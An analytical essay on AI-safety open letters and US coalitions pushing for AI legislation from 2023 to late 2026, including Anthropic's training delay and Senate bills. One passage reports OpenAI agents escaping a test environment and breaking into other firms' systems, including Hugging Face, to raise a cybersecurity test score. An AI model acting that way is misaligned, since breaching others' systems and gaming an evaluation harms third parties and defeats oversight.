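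The American order seems to have had even more varied causes. Bruce Reed, one of Biden's senior aides, said the president had been struck by fake images of himself and by software that copies voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI.

ChatGPT is the best explanation for why governments acted in 2023 and not in 2021. There would almost certainly have been hearings on jobs, copyright and disinformation even without the letters. A summit on the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) seems much less likely without alarmed experts. But those experts also raised the alarm in private meetings, interviews and resignations, and nobody knows how much the letters added.

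Much of this did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name that February, and the American one dropped "safety" from its name in June. The AI Safety Summit series had become the AI Impact Summit by its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi. The European rules on general-purpose models have held up better. They are in a statute, which is harder to undo than an executive order. The letters also contributed less to these rules than to the other measures.

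### Red lines and superintelligence

The next two declarations again asked for restrictions. On 22 September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They left the choice of red lines to governments but suggested some, such as keeping AI from commanding nuclear weapons. Two days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the signers' deadline, governments had not reached an agreement.

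The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, came out on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 50,000 people had signed it by November, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signers wanted a ban on building it until the public strongly supported doing so and scientists broadly agreed that companies would do it "safely and controllably".

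The call for a superintelligence ban had the most varied group of signers of any AI letter up to then. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter.

The signers seem to have had different things in mind, as did those of the 1983 resolution on human genes. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), collects their comments and now carries a later date than the launch. Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Moore called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary". Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". They can all support the same sentence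 for now because nobody has to decide yet what would count as consensus.

In a poll the institute published with the statement, 30 percent of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent wanted to wait for confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have got this figure by subtracting the 5 percent who favoured unregulated development from 100. But a person can want regulation and also want to win a race, so 64 percent, the total of the first two groups, is the better figure.

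The statement is not specific enough for an inspector to enforce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to be fatal if anyone builds it soon, has worked out what enforcement might involve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Inspectors would monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with more than sixteen of the leading AI chips of the early 2020s (sixteen were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

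An inspector could check compliance with these rules, but they go far beyond the statement. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the proposed limit. The agreement would therefore stop companies, possibly for decades, from training new models on a scale that was already ordinary. It would also restrict some research into better algorithms. Some of the 50,000 signatories would surely accept that, but they did not agree to it by signing the statement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet.

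The Trump administration was hostile from the start. Kratsios had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk, and the week before the launch David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". The institute then turned to building a domestic political alliance, which published the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026.

### The economists and the employees

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that some signers had doubts. Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, signed but called the text "too weak" because it gave the government no principle to follow.

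The most interesting signer was probably Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who had long been sceptical of grand claims for AI. He told Guggenheim that the past year's progress had surprised him, though he still thought Amodei's forecasts of job losses were unrealistic. He expected AI to be able to do perhaps 10 percent of jobs within ten years. His signature suggests that concern about AI had spread beyond the people who usually raised it. Congress was already putting off the subject, and senior Democrats privately preferred to wait for the next Congress before proposing legislation on frontier AI.

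Two weeks later, on 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published Pacing the Frontier (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the language "notably careful and slightly vague".

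The letter is cautious partly because of who employs its signers. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Few companies would let their chief scientist sign a protest against them, so the letter is better understood as a joint request from staff and management. Management's support may have made the letter more useful in Washington, because it showed officials that the industry would not fight the idea. It also makes the thousand signatures weaker evidence that the signers were independently alarmed.

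The letter appeared at a bad moment for the industry's reputation. On 21 July OpenAI had revealed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment. They had broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The breach came before the letter, so the pause cannot be attributed to the letter. The pause did not last, and in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a big advance.

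### Company heads call for a slowdown

On 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety, Amodei published an essay that called for slower development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed in social media posts that day (Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Amodei wanted every frontier company to have outside evaluators working inside it. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree, with government help, on limits to the pace of progress, and he called for an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. He said that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

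Amodei took the word for the policy from the employees' letter, which he had signed, and linked to it. The letter also gave him some assurance that employees at rival companies wanted the policy too. But he gave two other reasons for changing his mind: AI was speeding up the development of AI, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of badly behaved agents might do if they were more capable.

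The company heads describe a situation in which each would slow down if sure that the others would. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but it is easier to solve than one. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would prefer to race even if it knew that the others had stopped, so a public call for restraint would be useless.

Roussel and colleagues model a similar choice for two governments. Each can pause, or race and accept a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both race if their leaders think losing control of AI would do little harm compared with losing the race, and both pause if they think it would do far more. Between these extremes, each would pause if the other did but race if the other raced, so it helps to know what the other side intends. The model also allows for a case where the government that is ahead pauses while its weaker rival sees a chance to catch up.

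They argue that leaders increasingly see the cost as high, and cite the 2023 letters as part of the evidence. This is a little circular, because two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Most signers also do not run governments, and a company that meant to keep racing would have good reason to say it wanted to slow down.

The chief executives' agreement was first tested seventeen days later, on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as outside evaluators, oversight by company boards and a vague mention of future laws, and sums up the message as telling companies to press ahead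 and police themselves. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as the answer. It gave the companies official approval for outside evaluators, the easiest part of Amodei's plan, but set no limit on pace.

### What the signers could have done themselves

Scientists' signatures help most when officials doubt that a danger is real, as many did in early 2023. Officials learn less each time the same people sign. Bengio signed all four declarations from 2023 and 2025, so officials already knew his position by the last one.

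Celebrities attract readers who would not otherwise open a story about AI policy. Bloomberg Law and Transformer both named a member of the British royal family first in their headlines about the superintelligence statement. However, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex have no power to slow the training of AI models.

Employees can put pressure on AI companies because they are hard to replace. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman, which it did within days. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs, though investors were also pushing for his return. The signers of Pacing the Frontier made no threat and, unlike the biologists who put off their own experiments in 1974, promised nothing about their own work. Many also have a great deal of money at stake. In July 2026, employees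 of Anthropic and people from OpenAI's foundation attended an event in San Francisco called "What should we do with all this money?" Someone who owns shares in one laboratory has good reason to want a slowdown that applies to all of them.

How awkward it is for a chief executive to go back on a signature depends on what the text commits the signer to. In May 2023 Altman told senators that he favoured a government agency to license the most powerful models, and two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies could release a model would be "disastrous". He had changed his mind about licences without contradicting the statement, which does not mention them.

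### Anthropic's delay

The clearest change in a signer's conduct came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment and related work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones.

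Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would give everyone else two to three more days before dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The gain is small because Anthropic is delaying only the training run, so its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and apply the improvements in January. Both Amodei and Lifland could be right, since a delay can hurt one company's position in the race without slowing the race much.

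Lifland expects more from the waiting period. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait for as long as AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later than otherwise. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay it by about two months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

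Investors do not seem to have thought the delay would be costly, although Anthropic's shares may have risen for other reasons. They rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, when the company had been on the stock market for eleven days (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). A few weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, so the company was slowing from an unusually fast pace.

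In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent December on the later stages anyway. Another thought the pause was more than a delay, and pointed to Anthropic's other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. The public cannot check what the company would otherwise have done in those weeks, though evaluators inside it might be able to.

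No declaration had asked Anthropic to delay this training run. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The same worries most likely led him to sign the letters and to delay the run, and he might well have delayed it without signing anything. The employees' letter may have made the decision easier to explain to staff and rivals. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

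## Left–right coalitions and AI legislation, 2025–2026

Anthropic could delay its own training run, but only a government can make its rivals delay theirs. Since 2025, American conservatives and progressives have pressed the federal government to restrain AI companies, sometimes together. They helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, although Republican leaders and the White House wanted it to. By early December 2026, they had not persuaded Congress to pass a law on the safety of the most advanced models.

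### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a huge tax and spending bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their laws regulating AI for ten years. Overriding state laws with a federal law on the same subject is called preemption. This was an extreme form of it, because the bill offered no federal rules to replace the suspended ones. Supporters said fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies down in a race with China. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, later admitted she had not known the clause was there.

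Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium in May. About 260 state legislators did the same in June, followed by 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media feared losing state laws on chatbots and fake sexual images. Musicians in Tennessee had just won a state law against AI copies of their voices. Steve Bannon rallied conservatives against the moratorium on his programme, and Senate Democrats opposed it throughout. Even the industry was divided, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic arguing against the moratorium in the *New York Times*.

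Few of these people worked together, so they were hardly a coalition in the strict sense, but they didn't need to be. A governor who disliked taking orders from Washington and a mother who blamed a chatbot for her child's death could both ask for the same clause to be removed without agreeing on what should replace it.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. The bill was going through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes clauses unrelated to the budget. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the most important holdout. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses.

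The deal lasted about a day. The exemptions applied only to laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics on both sides thought companies would use those words to challenge almost any law. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, saying the clause could let big technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Soon after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

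The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because Cruz voted to delete the clause once he had lost. Republicans had 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats and their allies voted to delete it, four Republicans were enough. Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Susan Collins of Maine were already against the clause, so the contest was probably over one or two more votes.

Even so, this is good evidence that a left–right alignment can change a result. Stopping a measure is usually easier than passing one, but this clause was already in a bill that Republicans were determined to pass within days. The opponents could not filibuster the bill, so they needed a majority to remove the clause.

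Blackburn's withdrawal also came straight after child-safety advocates and conservatives had rejected the new wording, and she named the people she thought it would hurt. This is nearly conclusive evidence that the objections changed her position, but it doesn't show whose objections mattered. Nashville's music industry might have been enough to change her mind. Five weeks later she also announced that she was running for governor, and governors had good reason to dislike the clause.

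### Later attempts to override the states

Republicans soon tried again. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were offering colleagues new preemption language. They hoped to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Thirty-six attorneys general and several Republican governors objected, and in December the House leadership left the language out.

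Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, but the White House announced in a fact sheet, archived by The American Presidency Project, that Trump "Ensures a National Policy Framework" for AI. The privacy group EPIC contested every federal attempt at preemption from December 2025 until at least late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

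The administration also asked Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to the policy database AGORA's entry on the *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not enacted the plan.

California adopted a safety law for frontier AI in September 2025, less than three months after the Senate's 99–1 vote, and New York and Illinois have adopted their own. These laws are the most concrete thing the vote protected, since the original moratorium would have made them unenforceable. The left–right opposition in Washington kept it possible for states to pass such laws, but Democrats control all three legislatures, and the majorities that passed the laws were mostly left-wing.

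### The price of a federal safety law

In June 2026 six House members, three from each party, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main authors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers would have to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, meaning a foreseeable chance of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They would also have to cover the risk that a model used inside the company might get around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and the largest companies would face audits twice a year.

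In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, but they could still regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called overriding the states a "generational mistake". He runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI rules and had already bought advertisements against the idea in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but he also opposed it because it would override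 the states.

The draft was arguably a decent trade for somebody who worries mainly about catastrophes. It covered the most dangerous models, introduced audits, and gave the states their powers back after three years. Critics objected that three years is a very long time in AI, and that Congress had shown little ability to fix a weak law after passing it. They also expected the override to reach further in practice than its drafters claimed.

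The alliance may also be part of the explanation. Keeping state laws was the only demand that child-safety advocates, unions and safety researchers had won together. A group that gave it up in return for audits would have annoyed partners who cared little about audits. Republicans would not support a federal safety bill without some preemption of state laws, so the position that had united the groups against the moratorium made such a bill harder for them to accept.

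### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The moratorium's opponents had agreed only on stopping it. The Future of Life Institute, which had just organised the Statement on Superintelligence, tried to get a similar range of people to agree on what they wanted. The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration of 4 March 2026.

Participants wrote the text at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The New Orleans meeting was closed, and the organisers excluded the AI industry. By contrast, the heads of three leading laboratories had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Excluding companies let the signers ask for things that no chief executive would accept. However, lawmakers tend to ask what the industry would accept, and they could not learn that from the declaration.

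The backers included the teachers' union AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology arm of the AFL-CIO union federation, and the consumer group Public Citizen. Backers on the right included the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, and the broadcasters Bannon and Glenn Beck. Ralph Nader signed, as did Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. Several signatories, including Susan Rice and Yoshua Bengio, had also signed the superintelligence statement. Unlike that statement, the declaration had the support of large membership organisations. Unions can bargain over AI in their contracts, and church networks can reach voters who do not read open letters.

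The institute counts 33 principles, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34. They fall under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, human agency and liberty, and holding companies accountable. Some are closer to slogans, but others are precise enough to write into law: AI systems would have no legal personhood, companies would have to label bots, and executives could face criminal charges for certain serious harms.

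In the institute's polling, the principle with the most support, at 83 percent, was "Humanity must remain in control of AI". It is so general that hardly anyone could object to it and no inspector could enforce it. Support seems to fall as questions come closer to asking people to give something up. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73 percent worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, but only 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The polls asked different questions of different people, so the size of the gap between their results means little. Still, 55 percent is a majority, and many campaigns have succeeded with less support.

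There were 33 principles, so a signer could care about three and tolerate the rest. That is an easy way to get a long list of names, but it doesn't show which principles the groups would support with money or votes. The institute did spend money on an advertising campaign, with a budget of up to $8 million, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which were electing a senator in November.

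### Sanders and Bannon

On 15 September the institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, where Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. The timing was favourable because three days earlier Amodei had called for slower AI development, and rival executives had agreed. The speakers and audience included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the investor Frank McCourt, the actress Ashley Judd, and two parents whose children had killed themselves after harmful conversations with chatbots.

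Sanders said that AI might escape human control and that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. Bannon praised his summary of the risk, and both men attacked the billionaires who run the AI companies. But Sanders wanted Congress to legislate, while Bannon wanted Trump to use his executive powers because he thought the technology was so complicated that legislation would take too long (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*).

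Sanders and Bannon disagreed even more about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" from the Chinese Communist Party and cut off its access to American chips, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). These plans could conflict, because a government trying to cripple another's AI industry will find it harder to get that government to agree to inspections. A supporter of Bannon's plan could reply that pressure would push Beijing to negotiate.

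Neither Bannon nor Sanders could expect action that week. Bannon wanted orders from Trump, who the day before had called fears about existential risk "a hoax" and rejected new federal limits. Sanders needed Congress to act, but the House was leaving on Thursday until after the election. Speaker Mike Johnson said that lawmakers might "potentially" need to set guardrails but ruled out a moratorium, saying, "We will lose the race."

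Appearing together may still have had some value, because it showed Republicans that criticising AI companies would not mark them as left-wing. But onlookers could learn only that both wings were angry, which most members of Congress already knew.

### The superintelligence ban

Eight days later, lawmakers unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders had been working on with Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

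The bill was stricter than the declarations behind it. It proposed a permanent ban, while the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition that could be lifted under certain conditions. In 2002, some opponents of cloning similarly moved from seeking a moratorium to seeking a permanent ban, and lost some of their liberal signers. Signing the statement therefore does not necessarily mean supporting the bill.

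A new cabinet department is also an odd thing to ask of conservatives, since many of the right-wing signers dislike federal agencies nearly as much as they dislike technology companies. Sanders and Casar both caucus with the Democrats, and their bill had little chance in a Republican Congress.

### The letter to the Senate

More modest proposals were already under discussion in the Senate. On 16 September, the day after the assembly, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to its two party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer (ARI, 2026). Their main demands were that the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards, that independent evaluators be required to examine advanced models and how companies develop them, and that federal law be a minimum that states can add to.

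A committee could use these requests, though the signers left Congress to decide which agency would write the standards and which models they would cover. The signers did not ask for a pause or a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute signed anyway, and so did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a far stricter regime. Both evidently thought a smaller measure that might pass was worth supporting.

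The letter's signers were less politically mixed than the declaration's. Most were consumer, democracy or AI safety groups, and the best-known conservative organisation was the Institute for Family Studies. No union or church signed, and neither did Bannon or Beck. The coalition may have shrunk once the demands became specific. Or ARI's allies may have put the letter together in a few days and asked only groups that already worked on AI bills. Nobody has published a list of those who declined, so it isn't possible to tell from the names alone which explanation is right.

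### Why the Senate talks stalled

Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating the bill that seemed most likely to pass. It would give AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might get the power to make developers prove they were taking reasonable steps. The draft would also override state AI laws.

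Bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill went from hopeful to stuck in less than three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By the next day, Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns, and senators were arguing about how far to go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold, 2026). On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the chance to act before the midterms "essentially shut". By 29 September the talks had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

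The senators disagreed about who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, while Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges" and was wary of giving the Commerce Department so much power. Cruz also seems to have had different dangers in mind from the groups that wrote to Thune and Schumer. He described the subject as catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. The groups were at least as worried about AI agents escaping their developers' control, which had happened that summer.

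Preemption also divided them. Cruz said any federal standard had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws, but the letter-writers opposed doing so. Most senators said they wanted to prevent a catastrophe, but they could not agree on what should happen to those laws. The dispute resembles the one over cloning, in which nearly everyone wanted to ban cloning babies but disagreement over research prevented a ban.

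The calendar explains why there was no vote in September but little else, since Cruz had already cancelled a committee session planned for before the August break. Trump's opposition probably mattered more, because a Republican senator had little to gain by making painful concessions for a bill that the president might veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) likewise cites both the lack of consensus and Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

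*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that another left–right pair in the Senate, Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed party leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Hawley also wanted mandatory testing before release. In late September, Nix (2026) still found little agreement on what to do, in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*. Having several bipartisan bills at once may have made agreement harder, because senators could favour action without supporting any particular bill.

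### One day in September

On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give it access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz blocked the request, as any senator can.

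The refusal is weak evidence about how much support the bill had. Senators often make such requests expecting an objection, to get it on the record. Warner almost certainly did not expect all 99 colleagues to agree to a bill that did not yet have a number. In a regular vote, the bill would probably have needed 60 votes.

The same day, Trump and six AI and chip companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" to check whether their systems behave as intended, and to stop their AI tools from getting into other people's computers. The text makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". When a reporter asked why the companies deserved trust, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people." He also told reporters he might set up a ten-person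 board to police AI safety.

The accord weakly met one of the three demands in the 16 September letter, independent audits, and did not meet the other two. The groups behind the letter had warned two weeks earlier that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. Johnson could also cite the accord. He praised the industry's internal and external reviews and promised no legislation. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market launches in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

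The accord probably did not stop a bill that would otherwise have passed, because the Senate talks had already stalled. The White House probably wanted an agreement because pressure had built since the Hugging Face breach in July, both from campaign groups and from the executives' own warnings. Even Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium in 2025, was talking about some form of certification.

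### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November election and take over in January 2027. It is hard to call this a vote about AI. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main campaign issue, though Sanders said it had become a major one nationwide. Investors apparently expected the result to hurt the industry, since technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the following days.

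| Measure | Main terms | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Audits and safety plans for the largest developers; three-year override of state laws on AI development | Discussion draft published in June; not law |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models; override of state laws | Talks stalled before the election; not law |
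| AI Safety Board bill | Binding standards; access to models 45 days before release | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban; new cabinet department | Unveiled on 23 September; not law |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and outside audits | Signed, but nobody can enforce it |

Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets will expire. Cruz had mentioned the weeks between the election and January as a possible time for his bill, but Shepard and Birnbaum reported that Congress would probably use that time for the Pentagon's budget.

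In the House, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran are launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). It would be the first caucus in Congress to focus on the safety and security of advanced AI. Whitesides rejects the choice between doing nothing and banning AI, so the group's position differs from that of Sanders. A caucus cannot approve bills, so its usefulness will depend on whether its members can persuade the committees that do.

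Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint congressional committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Such a committee might matter more than any single bill, because a permanent committee employs staff who learn the subject. Sanders is still calling for a pause and a ban. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, doubts that it will ever regulate companies that help pay for its members' campaigns.

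The Democrats will be able to decide what reaches the floor, but they will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster and Trump's signature to make a law. A left–right coalition should therefore be more useful to them in 2027 than it was in 2026, when the people it most needed to persuade also controlled the agenda.

### The data centre votes

On the day of the midterms, residents in ten states voted on ballot measures about data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures to restrict construction. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Trump had predicted in September that technology companies would make communities "happy"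 about data centres.

The voters' reasons included electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The ballot had already settled the wording, so people worried about superintelligence could vote the same way as people worried about their wells without negotiating or appearing together publicly. Nobody could filibuster, and no committee chairman could cancel the vote. In Washington, by contrast, people who disliked AI for different reasons first had to write a text together and then find a majority among politicians who had other things to bargain over.

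Data centres are less unpopular than the near-clean sweep suggests, because people organise ballot measures where opposition is already strong. The votes are also weak evidence about AI policy, since most of the voters' complaints would apply to any factory that used as much power. A company that loses in one town can try another, where the first town's voters have no reason to keep opposing it. These votes may raise the cost of building and slow some projects, but they do not restrict what companies train in the data centres they already have.

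### Blocking and passing

These coalitions appear much better at blocking legislation than at passing it. Their opponents failed to override state laws in July 2025, December 2025 and 2026, but over the same period Congress passed none of the safety bills the coalitions wanted. This is to be expected, because people can vote against a clause for different reasons, but to pass a law they have to agree on who tests the models, what counts as unsafe and what the states may do.

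Nearly everyone in Washington is better at blocking legislation than at passing it. Cruz stopped Warner's bill on his own, and *Lobbying and policy change* found that most campaigns to change policy fail. So the record would look much the same if combining left and right had made no difference. The coalitions' supporters need to show that these coalitions block more, or pass less, than a one-sided alliance would have in their place, but there is no such alliance to compare them with.

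There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. The three fights over preemption involved many of the same people and the same idea, so they are closer to one success than to three. All the failures happened in a single Congress, with one party in charge and a president who opposed regulation. A different Congress, majority or president might have changed several results at once.

The first preemption fight is the strongest evidence, because opponents had to win a majority to remove a clause already in the bill. It supports only the limited claim that in 2025 a few Republicans who disagreed with Democrats about most things could stop their own leaders from suspending state AI laws. The data centre votes also count against any simple rule about blocking, because voters adopted new restrictions, often by wide agreement, when they only had to answer yes or no.

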